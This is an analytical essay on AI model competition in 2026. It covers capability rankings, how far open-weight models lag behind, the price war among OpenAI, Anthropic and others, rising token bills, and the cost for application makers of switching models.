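Google fell well behind in 2026 and then caught up. In February, its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two weeks earlier. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it with 157.7. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the leaders were practically level at that point.

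Over the next six months Google released only its smaller Flash models. By late September the best of these was 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which has a different scale. On 30 September Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched Astra with 53 points, 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). An application maker that depended on Google would have waited more than half a year for this model.

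Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google back in first place on 28 October, but the lead was brief. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored a point higher than Carbon, but Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks it third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. Carbon had launched for selected users only, so most application makers couldn't have bought it while it was in first place.

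Carbon ranked first overall but had the top score on only four of the index's nine tests. It trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at coding and several rivals on a test of office work, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. A company like Harvey or Cursor needs to know which model is best in its own field, and the overall ranking may not show that.

Ordinary users might barely notice the gaps between models. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In the week of 9–15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1507 (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). With ratings that close, people would prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's about 53% of the time. The best Chinese models were about 40 points behind Gemini, so people would prefer Gemini's answer to theirs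 about 56% of the time.

Models can differ much more on long, difficult jobs. In Anthropic's figures for the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 successfully completed about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which both scored about 21%. OpenAI released a newer model the following week, so the comparison was soon outdated. Still, using the second-best model is a bigger disadvantage for a maker of autonomous agents than for a maker of a simple chatbot.

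### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the world's best model at the earlier date.

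Other estimates vary with the kind of test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with published questions from those with secret ones.

| Test | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
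| ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with published questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

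The difference between published and secret questions is probably the most important one for application makers, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and customers' own tasks are more like the secret questions. This fits Nishball, Patel and Cheang's view that open-weight models are worse at real work than their scores suggest. By August, though, Patel's firm had become more positive about the newest open-weight models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, including Patel, judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

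A lag measured in months can also be misleading. Scaling01's Substack post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published figures nearly always measure the first. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on the same index, and nobody could know how long GLM's developer would need to close that gap.

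When frontier models improve faster, the same delay also means a bigger difference in quality. If open-weight models trail closed models by four months, they are four points behind when closed models gain one point a month and eight points behind when closed models gain two. So application makers that rely on open-weight models could be falling further behind their competitors even though the delay has hardly changed.

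### Does rivalry cause the pace?

Competition may have sped up progress. OpenAI's year-long leads ended around April 2024, when Demirer and colleagues see other developers starting to overtake it, and progress on the ECI sped up in the same month. But Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reinforcement learning and the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI, which had already been the leader, built the first of these, o1. It could have done so because rivals were catching up or because the technique was ready.

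More computing power is another explanation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that time horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, and slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizons proportionally.

Better methods matter at least as much as more compute. The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which summarizes work by Ho and colleagues. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By a speculative estimate from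 Epoch AI, xAI may have used five times that many for Grok 4 in 2025, but Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

Some improvements in methods are public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained small models using recipes and text collections published in different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Anyone can use these advances, including a developer with no rivals, though that developer would have less reason to hurry.

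Compute and algorithms explain how models improve, and rivalry may explain why companies pay so much for both. OpenRouter's figures show that a developer that falls behind can lose its customers within months. But short leads reduce the reward for getting ahead, which is the "winner's curse" that Nadella described. None of these studies compares today's market with one that has a single developer, so they don't show how much slower progress would be without competition. Rivalry probably speeds up progress, but an application maker shouldn't assume that it accounts for all recent progress or that progress would stop without it.

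### Could leads get longer?

The gaps above are mostly between models on sale, but developers also have stronger models they haven't released. OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out when fitting their trend. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the open-weight delay may be too low because of such unreleased models. The models on sale are the ones that matter to application makers, but a developer can use an internal model to build its next product or model.

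If AI does more of the research, the developer with the best AI could improve faster than everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this has gone at one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This suggests that Anthropic thinks it has valuable knowledge its rivals lack. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how much of the research AI performs, which would help outsiders track the effect.

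A sudden jump by one company can have more ordinary causes. When Anthropic's Mythos model beat the trend earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, may just have caught up, or that it may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't repeat every time. He also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, but thought it had not.

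Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways followers can catch up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The essay estimates that distillation can make training several times as efficient, which narrows a tenfold gap in compute but probably doesn't close it. Distillation also stops working if the leaders no longer sell access to their best models.

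Matching a capability that another developer has already reached takes much less compute than reaching it first. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need seven to ten months to catch up, compared with more than fifteen at the sixfold rate. The delays in the table fit the faster rates better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for instance, came within two ECI points of GPT-5 in under six months, with less than a tenth of the training compute by Epoch AI's rough estimates.

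So far, the evidence suggests that developers who fall behind can catch up. Google did so in 2026, when its rivals were already using AI heavily in their own research, but it has enormous computing resources, so its recovery is weak evidence that a smaller developer could do the same. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI still found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October, so Moonshot's release didn't prove Amodei wrong.

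Longer leads would hurt some application makers far more than others. In late 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues use. The models that handled programming requests on OpenRouter averaged 0.51, and those that handled translation requests averaged 0.32. A translation service could probably manage for years without the best model. Users of coding and legal tools switch to new models quickly, so the makers of those tools would have to pay whatever the leader charged or risk losing customers to a competitor that paid it.

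## What competition has done to model prices and to customers' bills

In September 2026 OpenAI charged twice as much per input token for its best model as it had in June. Less than four weeks later it was offering nearly the same performance for a fifth of that price. Total spending on model access was still rising. These facts don't conflict because people use "price" to mean four different quantities.

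### Four measures of price

The *list price* is the price a developer publishes for a million tokens of one kind, such as output tokens. Some large customers negotiate a lower price. The second premise is about *price per capability*, the lowest price of a fixed level of performance. This price falls whenever a cheaper model matches an older model's performance, even if no developer changes a list price.

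The *cost per finished task* is the number of tokens a task takes, including those used for reasoning and failed attempts, multiplied by their list prices. The *total bill* is that cost multiplied by the number of finished tasks.

The four can move in different directions. GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same list price as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But Lovable, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, needed about 25% fewer steps and 35–48% fewer tool calls with the new model than with the earlier one, according to a testimonial in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Lovable's cost per task therefore probably fell even though the list price didn't change. If its customers responded by building twice as many apps, its total bill would have risen.

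A lower list price doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical workloads at 40%. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the 40% saving holds at the default effort setting but that the new model costs more at maximum effort. Vonk's *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that customers can no longer turn off the model's reasoning. Those who used to may now pay for more output tokens per task.

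### Cheaper performance at steady prices, 2023 to 2025

Demirer and colleagues sorted the models on OpenRouter into bands by benchmark score and tracked the cheapest model in each band. The price of input tokens for performance at the level of GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. It fell faster for performance at the level of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

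The thousandfold figure is for the price of the cheapest model with a given score on published benchmarks, so application makers with demanding customers probably saw a smaller fall. But even a hundredfold fall would be enormous compared with price falls for almost any other business input.

In 2025, customers gained mostly from better models and little from lower prices per token. The average price they paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout the year. These figures leave out discounts for cached text, which OpenRouter didn't report at the time. On the quality index that Demirer and colleagues use, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December.

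Developers of closed models seldom changed their list prices. A closed model's price changed in 1.8% of weeks, or about once every 55 weeks, compared with 5.5% of weeks for open-weight models. Weighted by usage, the rates were 0.9% and 10.5%. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and the next version usually launched at about the same price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Closed models became cheaper relative to their capability mainly because developers sold better models at the old price.

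Open-weight models were also far cheaper to begin with. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that those with open weights cost 87% less per input token than closed models with the same benchmark score, after adjusting for age, developer and maximum input length. They round this to 90%. The study's headline figure for open models' share of tokens is under 30%, which doesn't fit its more detailed usage data. In those data, the share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers started using xAI's cheap coding model. In most months, well over half of usage went to models that cost eight to ten times as much as an open model with the same score. Either the scores don't measure something that customers care about, or customers distrust the open models' privacy, support or brand.

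Providers running the same open-weight model charged different prices for it. For some models, the standard deviation of providers' prices was as much as 1.7 times the average price, although Bertrand's theory predicts that they will all end up charging about the same. Faster providers charged more, which explains some of the spread but probably not all of it.

The average price also varied widely by use. In late 2025, requests about search engine optimization went to models costing an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while legal requests went to models averaging $0.16. Legal users were among the quickest to adopt new models, so keeping up with new releases doesn't have to be expensive.

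### The price war of 2026

Prices for top models rose before they fell. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.1*. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* price page. In April 2026, OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, roughly doubling the price, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. The input price of OpenAI's flagship had quadrupled in under six months while Anthropic and Google were competing with it.

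The price cuts began in the summer. The dates and most of the prices below come from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI sells its models in four tiers, which from cheapest to most expensive are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. It added Astra in September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
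| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, preview | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna, preview | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, launch | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, price cut | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, price cut | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, launch | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, launch | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
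| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, launch | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, launch | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, launch | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, launch | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| 27 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, launch | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |

The first big cut came on 30 July, three weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, with no change to Sol. Anthropic had planned to raise Claude Sonnet 5's launch price of $2 for input and $10 for output, but on 10 August it made that price permanent. On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new prices as promotional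 and available until at least 21 November, and OpenAI's price page lists the same figures.

In September, Anthropic first cut the price of cached tokens from $1 to $0.25 with Fable 5.1, while keeping input and output prices the same as Fable 5's. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models, and the press covered the two releases within an hour of each other. Both new OpenAI models cost half as much as their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), and Anthropic cut the price of Opus (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). xAI had released Grok 4.7 the day before and promoted it as good value, but the newer models removed much of its price advantage within 24 hours, according to Mills (2026) in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*.

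Woolf thought GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, and OpenAI replaced it after a week with GPT-6.1 Sol. The new model kept the same input and output prices but halved the price of cached tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. OpenAI then cut prices in its middle tier too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Terra at half of GPT-6.1 Sol's rates.

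At the 2025 rate, a closed model's price would have changed about once a year, but OpenAI cut the prices of all three GPT-5.6 models within six weeks of putting them on general sale. New versions also no longer kept their predecessors' prices. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did after its August discount.

Competition didn't lower every price, though. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both launched at $10 for input and $50 for output, more than OpenAI had charged for its flagship at any time in the previous year. On list price alone, GPT-6.1 Sol is no cheaper than GPT-5.1 was in November 2025. Its input price of $2 is higher, and its output price is the same.

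The price of a given level of capability, by contrast, has fallen sharply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, released 26 days after Astra, nearly matches it on coding, computer use and office work at a fifth of the price. Woolf found the two comparable in his own use. OpenAI also estimates that Luna performed about as well in July as the frontier models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task. That 17-fold fall in a year is slower than the 32-fold rate for GPT-4-level performance, but it is measured per task, which is closer to what an application maker pays for.

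Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the test. OpenAI also announced that Luna outperformed Claude Fable 5 at nearly 99% lower cost on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. But on the broader Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 scored 60 and Luna 51, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. An application maker whose customers' work resembles the exam could have saved almost all of its spending on Fable 5 by switching to Luna, but Luna could not have replaced Fable 5 for one that needed its wider abilities.

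### One coding job at June and September prices

List prices for three kinds of token are easier to compare when applied to one job. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug in a large program might re-read the conversation and files at each of many steps, for a total of 5 million cached tokens. It might also read 200,000 tokens of new input and write 50,000 tokens of output.

| | Tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol, June | GPT-6.1 Sol, September |
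|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 5,000,000 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| New input | 200,000 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 5,250,000 | $5.00 | $1.40 |

The job costs 72% less in September, and more than half of the saving comes from cached tokens. The table leaves out OpenAI's charge for first putting text into the cache, which is 1.25 times the input price for GPT-5.6 and later models. If the agent cached all of its new input, the totals would be $5.25 and $1.50, which makes little difference to the comparison.

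Anthropic's customers saved less on the same number of tokens. The job would cost $4.75 with Opus 5 and $2.80 with Opus 5.5, a drop of 41%. With Fable, the cost would fall 39%, from $9.50 to $5.75. Woolf estimates a much larger saving for Fable, 70–75%, because he assumes that cached tokens account for 96–99% of the cost of running coding agents. In this job, cached tokens are 95% of all tokens but only about half of the cost at June prices, so his 96–99% figure probably fits their share of tokens better than their share of cost.

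Using more tokens can easily cancel out the saving. An agent on GPT-6.1 Sol that used 3.6 times as many tokens of each kind would cost $5.04, slightly more than the June job. This could happen without anyone deciding to spend more, because the newer agent might read more files before it starts, check its work more often or keep trying when the older one would have given up. Customers can also choose settings that use more tokens, such as ultra, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 and which runs four agents in parallel by default. If each agent used as many tokens as the single agent did, the job would cost $5.60 at September prices.

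An application maker that insisted on OpenAI's flagship would have moved from Sol to Astra. Its customers would have got a better model, but the cost of the job would have nearly doubled, to $9.50, despite the price war.

### What made prices fall

Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic is the most obvious cause of the price cuts. In June, before any of the cuts, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering steep ones to win business customers from Anthropic, and that it expected Anthropic to do the same. 许 relayed the report to Chinese readers in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*.

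Several later pricing decisions look like direct responses to a competitor. Anthropic dropped its planned increase for Sonnet 5 eleven days after OpenAI's first cuts. Anthropic also set the cached price of Opus 5.5 at 5% of the input price, and OpenAI chose the same ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The matching ratio is stronger evidence than the timing, because companies that use similar chips and methods may find savings at about the same time, but lower costs alone wouldn't lead them to the same ratio within a week.

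Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the same companies were already competing in April, when OpenAI doubled its price. Something else must have changed between April and July, plausibly that open-weight models improved, closed models became cheaper to run, or both.

An open-weight model limits what developers can charge for closed models, the analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI*. Suppose an open model can do a job for $1, and a closed one does it well enough to save the customer another $3 of an employee's time. The closed model's developer can charge up to $4. If a new open model cuts that advantage to $0.50, the developer can charge only up to $1.50. The customer may keep using the closed model throughout, which would explain how open models could lower prices so much with a minority of usage.

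OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% and its middle one by 20%, but didn't cut the price of its best model. This pattern supports the idea that the pressure came from cheap models that were good enough for simple work. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the cuts, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro on that chart at its old price.

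The bug-fixing job shows how far Luna's price had to fall to approach DeepSeek's. DeepSeek launched its small V4 Flash model in April at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached tokens. If all the models use the same number of tokens, the job costs less than 6 cents with V4 Flash, compared with $1.00 with Luna in June, 20 cents after Luna's July price cut and under 10 cents with GPT-6 Luna in September. The price gap shrank from about 18-fold to less than twofold.

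Customers had also begun to leave. 许 writes that in June, DeepSeek was the fastest-growing software vendor among American companies on the spending platform Ramp, whose chief economist told reporters he hadn't expected them to use it. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, it became the most-used model on OpenRouter. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) and the Reuters report *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model*, published in Deccan Chronicle, both mention pressure on OpenAI from Chinese competitors.

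The main problem with this explanation is that open models were already about 90% cheaper than closed ones in 2025, when closed prices hardly changed. Presumably open models weren't yet good enough at the work that brings in most of the money, such as coding, to push closed prices down.

OpenAI itself credits efficiency. Its engineers had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) quotes the engineers explaining part of this work. Chips often sit idle while they wait for data from memory or for other chips to finish, and Sol found calculations the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip.

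These savings are real but too small to explain the price cut. If the two gains are separate, together they lower the cost by about 30%, but OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. OpenAI names other improvements, including better routing of requests between machines, but gives no figures for them. It's also odd that Sol, the model OpenAI's engineers were describing, got no price cut that day. Either Luna had become much cheaper to run for reasons OpenAI didn't explain, or OpenAI had been earning a very large margin on it at $1, or OpenAI accepted a thin margin or a loss to keep its customers.

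Anthropic attributes the lower price of Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computing. This explanation is easier to accept, because 20% off input and output is a plausible saving from one generation to the next.

Lower costs and rivalry also reinforce each other. A developer without spare capacity has little reason to undercut its rivals, but needing fewer chips per request frees some capacity and gives it a reason to start a price war. Rivalry then determines how much of the saving customers get. In the earlier example of a single developer selling to a single application maker, the developer passed on only half of a cost reduction. OpenAI's price cuts go well beyond the savings it has put figures on, which suggests that it had much less freedom to keep its savings than the developer in that example.

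Developers may be selling below cost to win customers before they list their shares, which is the least welcome possibility for application makers. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in the same week that the Journal reported its plans for price cuts, and Anthropic was preparing to list too. Both were losing billions of dollars because of the computing their systems need, according to 许. If so, prices would have to rise again once investors stopped accepting the losses, and application makers that had based their own prices on the lower ones would be in trouble.

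A developer can lose money overall without selling below cost, however, because training can account for the losses even if every request earns more than it costs to serve. Patience reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. A company selling most of its tokens below the cost of serving them is very unlikely to have earned that margin. But Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter, so the figure is weak evidence of margins at the new prices. OpenAI has released no comparable figure, and an 80% price cut leaves more doubt about whether it still charges more than its serving costs.

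A planned listing also gives developers a reason not to sell at a loss. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) points out that both companies have to convince investors that their businesses are sustainable. A growing loss on every request would make that harder.

Some of the low prices were announced as temporary. OpenAI guaranteed its August price for GPT-5.6 Sol for only three months, and Google scheduled its introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon to rise to $4 and $20 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). So far these time limits have mattered less than they might, because a cheaper model has tended to arrive before the old price could return. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol two months before that discount could end.

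The evidence supports the second premise. Competition, including from open-weight models, probably explains most of the timing of the 2026 price cuts and the size of the largest ones. Developers could afford the cuts because serving models had become cheaper. Over the longer run, technical progress must account for most of the decline, since squeezing profit margins could not produce a thousandfold fall. The case is weakest at the top of the market, where the price of the newest and best model rose.

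### Why bills rose while prices fell

Lower prices reduce total spending only if customers don't buy proportionally more. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. When the price falls, spending stays the same if the elasticity is one and rises if it is higher. People in the AI industry call this rise the Jevons paradox, after the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount used.

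Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of 1.08 to 1.11 from how usage of the same open-weight model moved between providers when one of them changed its price. Much of a provider's extra business comes from its competitors, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. The estimate therefore may not apply to the whole market, where it would mean that halving the price increased spending by 6–8%.

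The elasticity for the market as a whole is therefore lower, and they conclude that price cuts alone are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. If the elasticity were 0.5, for instance, halving the price would reduce spending by 29%. They don't rule out a stronger effect over several years, as companies find new uses for models.

Vercel, a cloud company that runs a gateway to many developers' models, found that total spending had increased even though the average cost per token in its October report was 43.3% of the April level. Customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Some of them were presumably new to the gateway, so a typical company's bill may not have grown. Woolf, who relays the figures, thinks models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper.

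Mills reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, told clients that falling prices were leading to more use and higher overall spending. This doesn't contradict the low elasticity, because the price cuts may not have caused the increase in use. Prices fell in the same months that models became able to do longer jobs, and customers would have bought more of the better models even at the old prices.

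Agents are a large part of the explanation. JPMorgan estimates that a task takes 3.5 times as many tokens when a company hands it to an agent, according to 许. That increase would nearly cancel the price cuts in the bug-fixing example, where 3.5 times the tokens would cost $4.90 at September prices, compared with $5.00 for the original job in June.

The number of jobs grows as well. A company that ran 1,000 such jobs in June would have paid $5,000. If only the price changed, it would pay $1,400 in October. If each job also used 3.5 times as many tokens and the company ran 1,500 jobs, it would pay $7,350.

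Some companies had lost control of their spending before the price war began. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year. OpenAI doubled its flagship's price only near the end of that period, so the overspending must have come mostly from heavier use. Salesforce expected to pay Anthropic about $300 million over the year. Goldman Sachs found companies whose spending on tokens had reached 10% of what they spent on staff. When GitHub switched to charging by the token in June, individual programmers could see what agents cost, and some calculated that one session cost $30–40, more than a month's subscription.

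A bigger bill is worth paying if the extra tokens produce useful work, but reports suggest that many don't. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he couldn't yet see a link between the company's rising token use and better products. He used the word "tokenmaxxing" for employees running pointless tasks to raise their usage figures. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of its heaviest AI users and told staff not to use AI for its own sake. Entelligence.AI, a data company, studied 2,444 businesses and calculated that only 18 cents of each dollar spent on tokens produced something of value to users, while 44 cents went to fixing bugs that AI had introduced. These figures depend on how the company classified the work, so they are rough at best. If they are even partly right, many customers could have saved more by giving their agents fewer pointless tasks than they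 saved from the price cuts.

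## How easily application makers can change models

When OpenAI cut its prices in the summer of 2026, its own customers immediately paid less. Anthropic's customers benefited only if they could switch to OpenAI, or if Anthropic believed they might. Most of the work of switching is not in the code. Andrew Ng thought switching might take only a few lines of code, and he may well be right about the code itself.

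### Why a threat to leave can be enough

An application maker may be able to change models even if it never does. Suppose it pays a developer $1 million a year and a rival offers an equally good model for $700,000, but its *switching cost*, in engineers' time and lost business, would be $100,000. Leaving would save $200,000 in the first year, so the developer has to cut its price to about $800,000 to keep the customer. If it does, the application maker gets a 20% discount without changing models. If the switching cost were $400,000, the developer wouldn't need to offer a discount unless the application maker expected the price gap to last more than a year.

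The developer also has to believe the customer's threat to switch, and it has more reason to if the customer is already *multihoming*, or using models from more than one developer at the same time. A company that sends 5% of its requests to a rival has already connected to the rival's API and tried the model on real work, so it has done some of the work of switching. Sending those requests to the rival may help the company more in negotiations than in its product.

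*Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter piece that retells reporting by The Information, describes an American bank that got a discount in much this way. After the bank started moving some work to Claude, OpenAI let it double its ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same price, roughly $40,000 a year. That is less than $7 per account per month, instead of the usual $20 or more. The bank is a user, not an application maker, but the bargaining works the same way.

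### What a change involves

When application makers change models, they can edit the API call quickly, but prompts take longer to adapt because developers add instructions over months to correct one model's habits. An instruction that stops one model from rambling might make another too brief. *Tool definitions*, which describe the software functions a model can use and the information each one needs, can cause similar problems if the new model interprets them differently.

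The application maker then has to rerun its tests and read the results. Suppose a contract-review product has 1,000 test questions and the old model answers 950 correctly. The new model could score 955 by fixing 30 old mistakes and making 25 new ones. Customers would then find that 25 things no longer work. These failures aren't visible in the total score, so somebody has to go through them.

Customers may want a new security review before another company processes their confidential documents. Buying models through a cloud platform can make the change easier. OpenAI's models became available on Google Cloud in October 2026, which put them on all three big American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Claude was already on all three. An application maker that buys Claude through its cloud provider can now try GPT without taking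 on a new supplier, and probably with less paperwork.

Fine-tuning a closed model makes it harder for an application maker to switch, because the developer keeps the adjusted weights. The application maker can reuse its training examples with another model, but has to pay for the training and testing again. With an open-weight model, it can take the fine-tuned weights to another inference provider.

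Losing cached text matters little in a planned move, since caches last only minutes or hours, but it adds to costs when software changes models in the middle of a job. With GPT-6.1 Sol, re-reading a 200,000-token conversation costs 2 cents from the cache, but 40 cents at the full input price, which applies when the job has just moved from another model. Choosing a model at the start of a job is therefore cheaper than changing models repeatedly during it.

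Contracts can delay a move even when the technical work is easy. Large buyers get discounts by committing to spend a certain amount. If a company has committed to $10 million and still has $4 million to spend, switching to a rival that offers to do the remaining work for $2.8 million may not save money, because the company may owe the $4 million anyway. The best time to leave is when the commitment runs out. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts at that point. In Parekh's retelling, managers at three software firms said that customers who reach the limit in their contract must negotiate a new one or pay higher prices. OpenAI gives them time to renegotiate.

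Replit, whose product builds apps from written descriptions, moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. The code changes took a few hours and the product adjustments a few days, less time than Replit had spent negotiating with Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单* (2026). Those times cover only the engineers' work and don't account for any loss of quality that customers noticed later. Replit was also better prepared than most companies because it already had a system for handling several models. Its *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026), from August, announced software that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and cost. A product with years of prompts written for one model would probably take longer to move.

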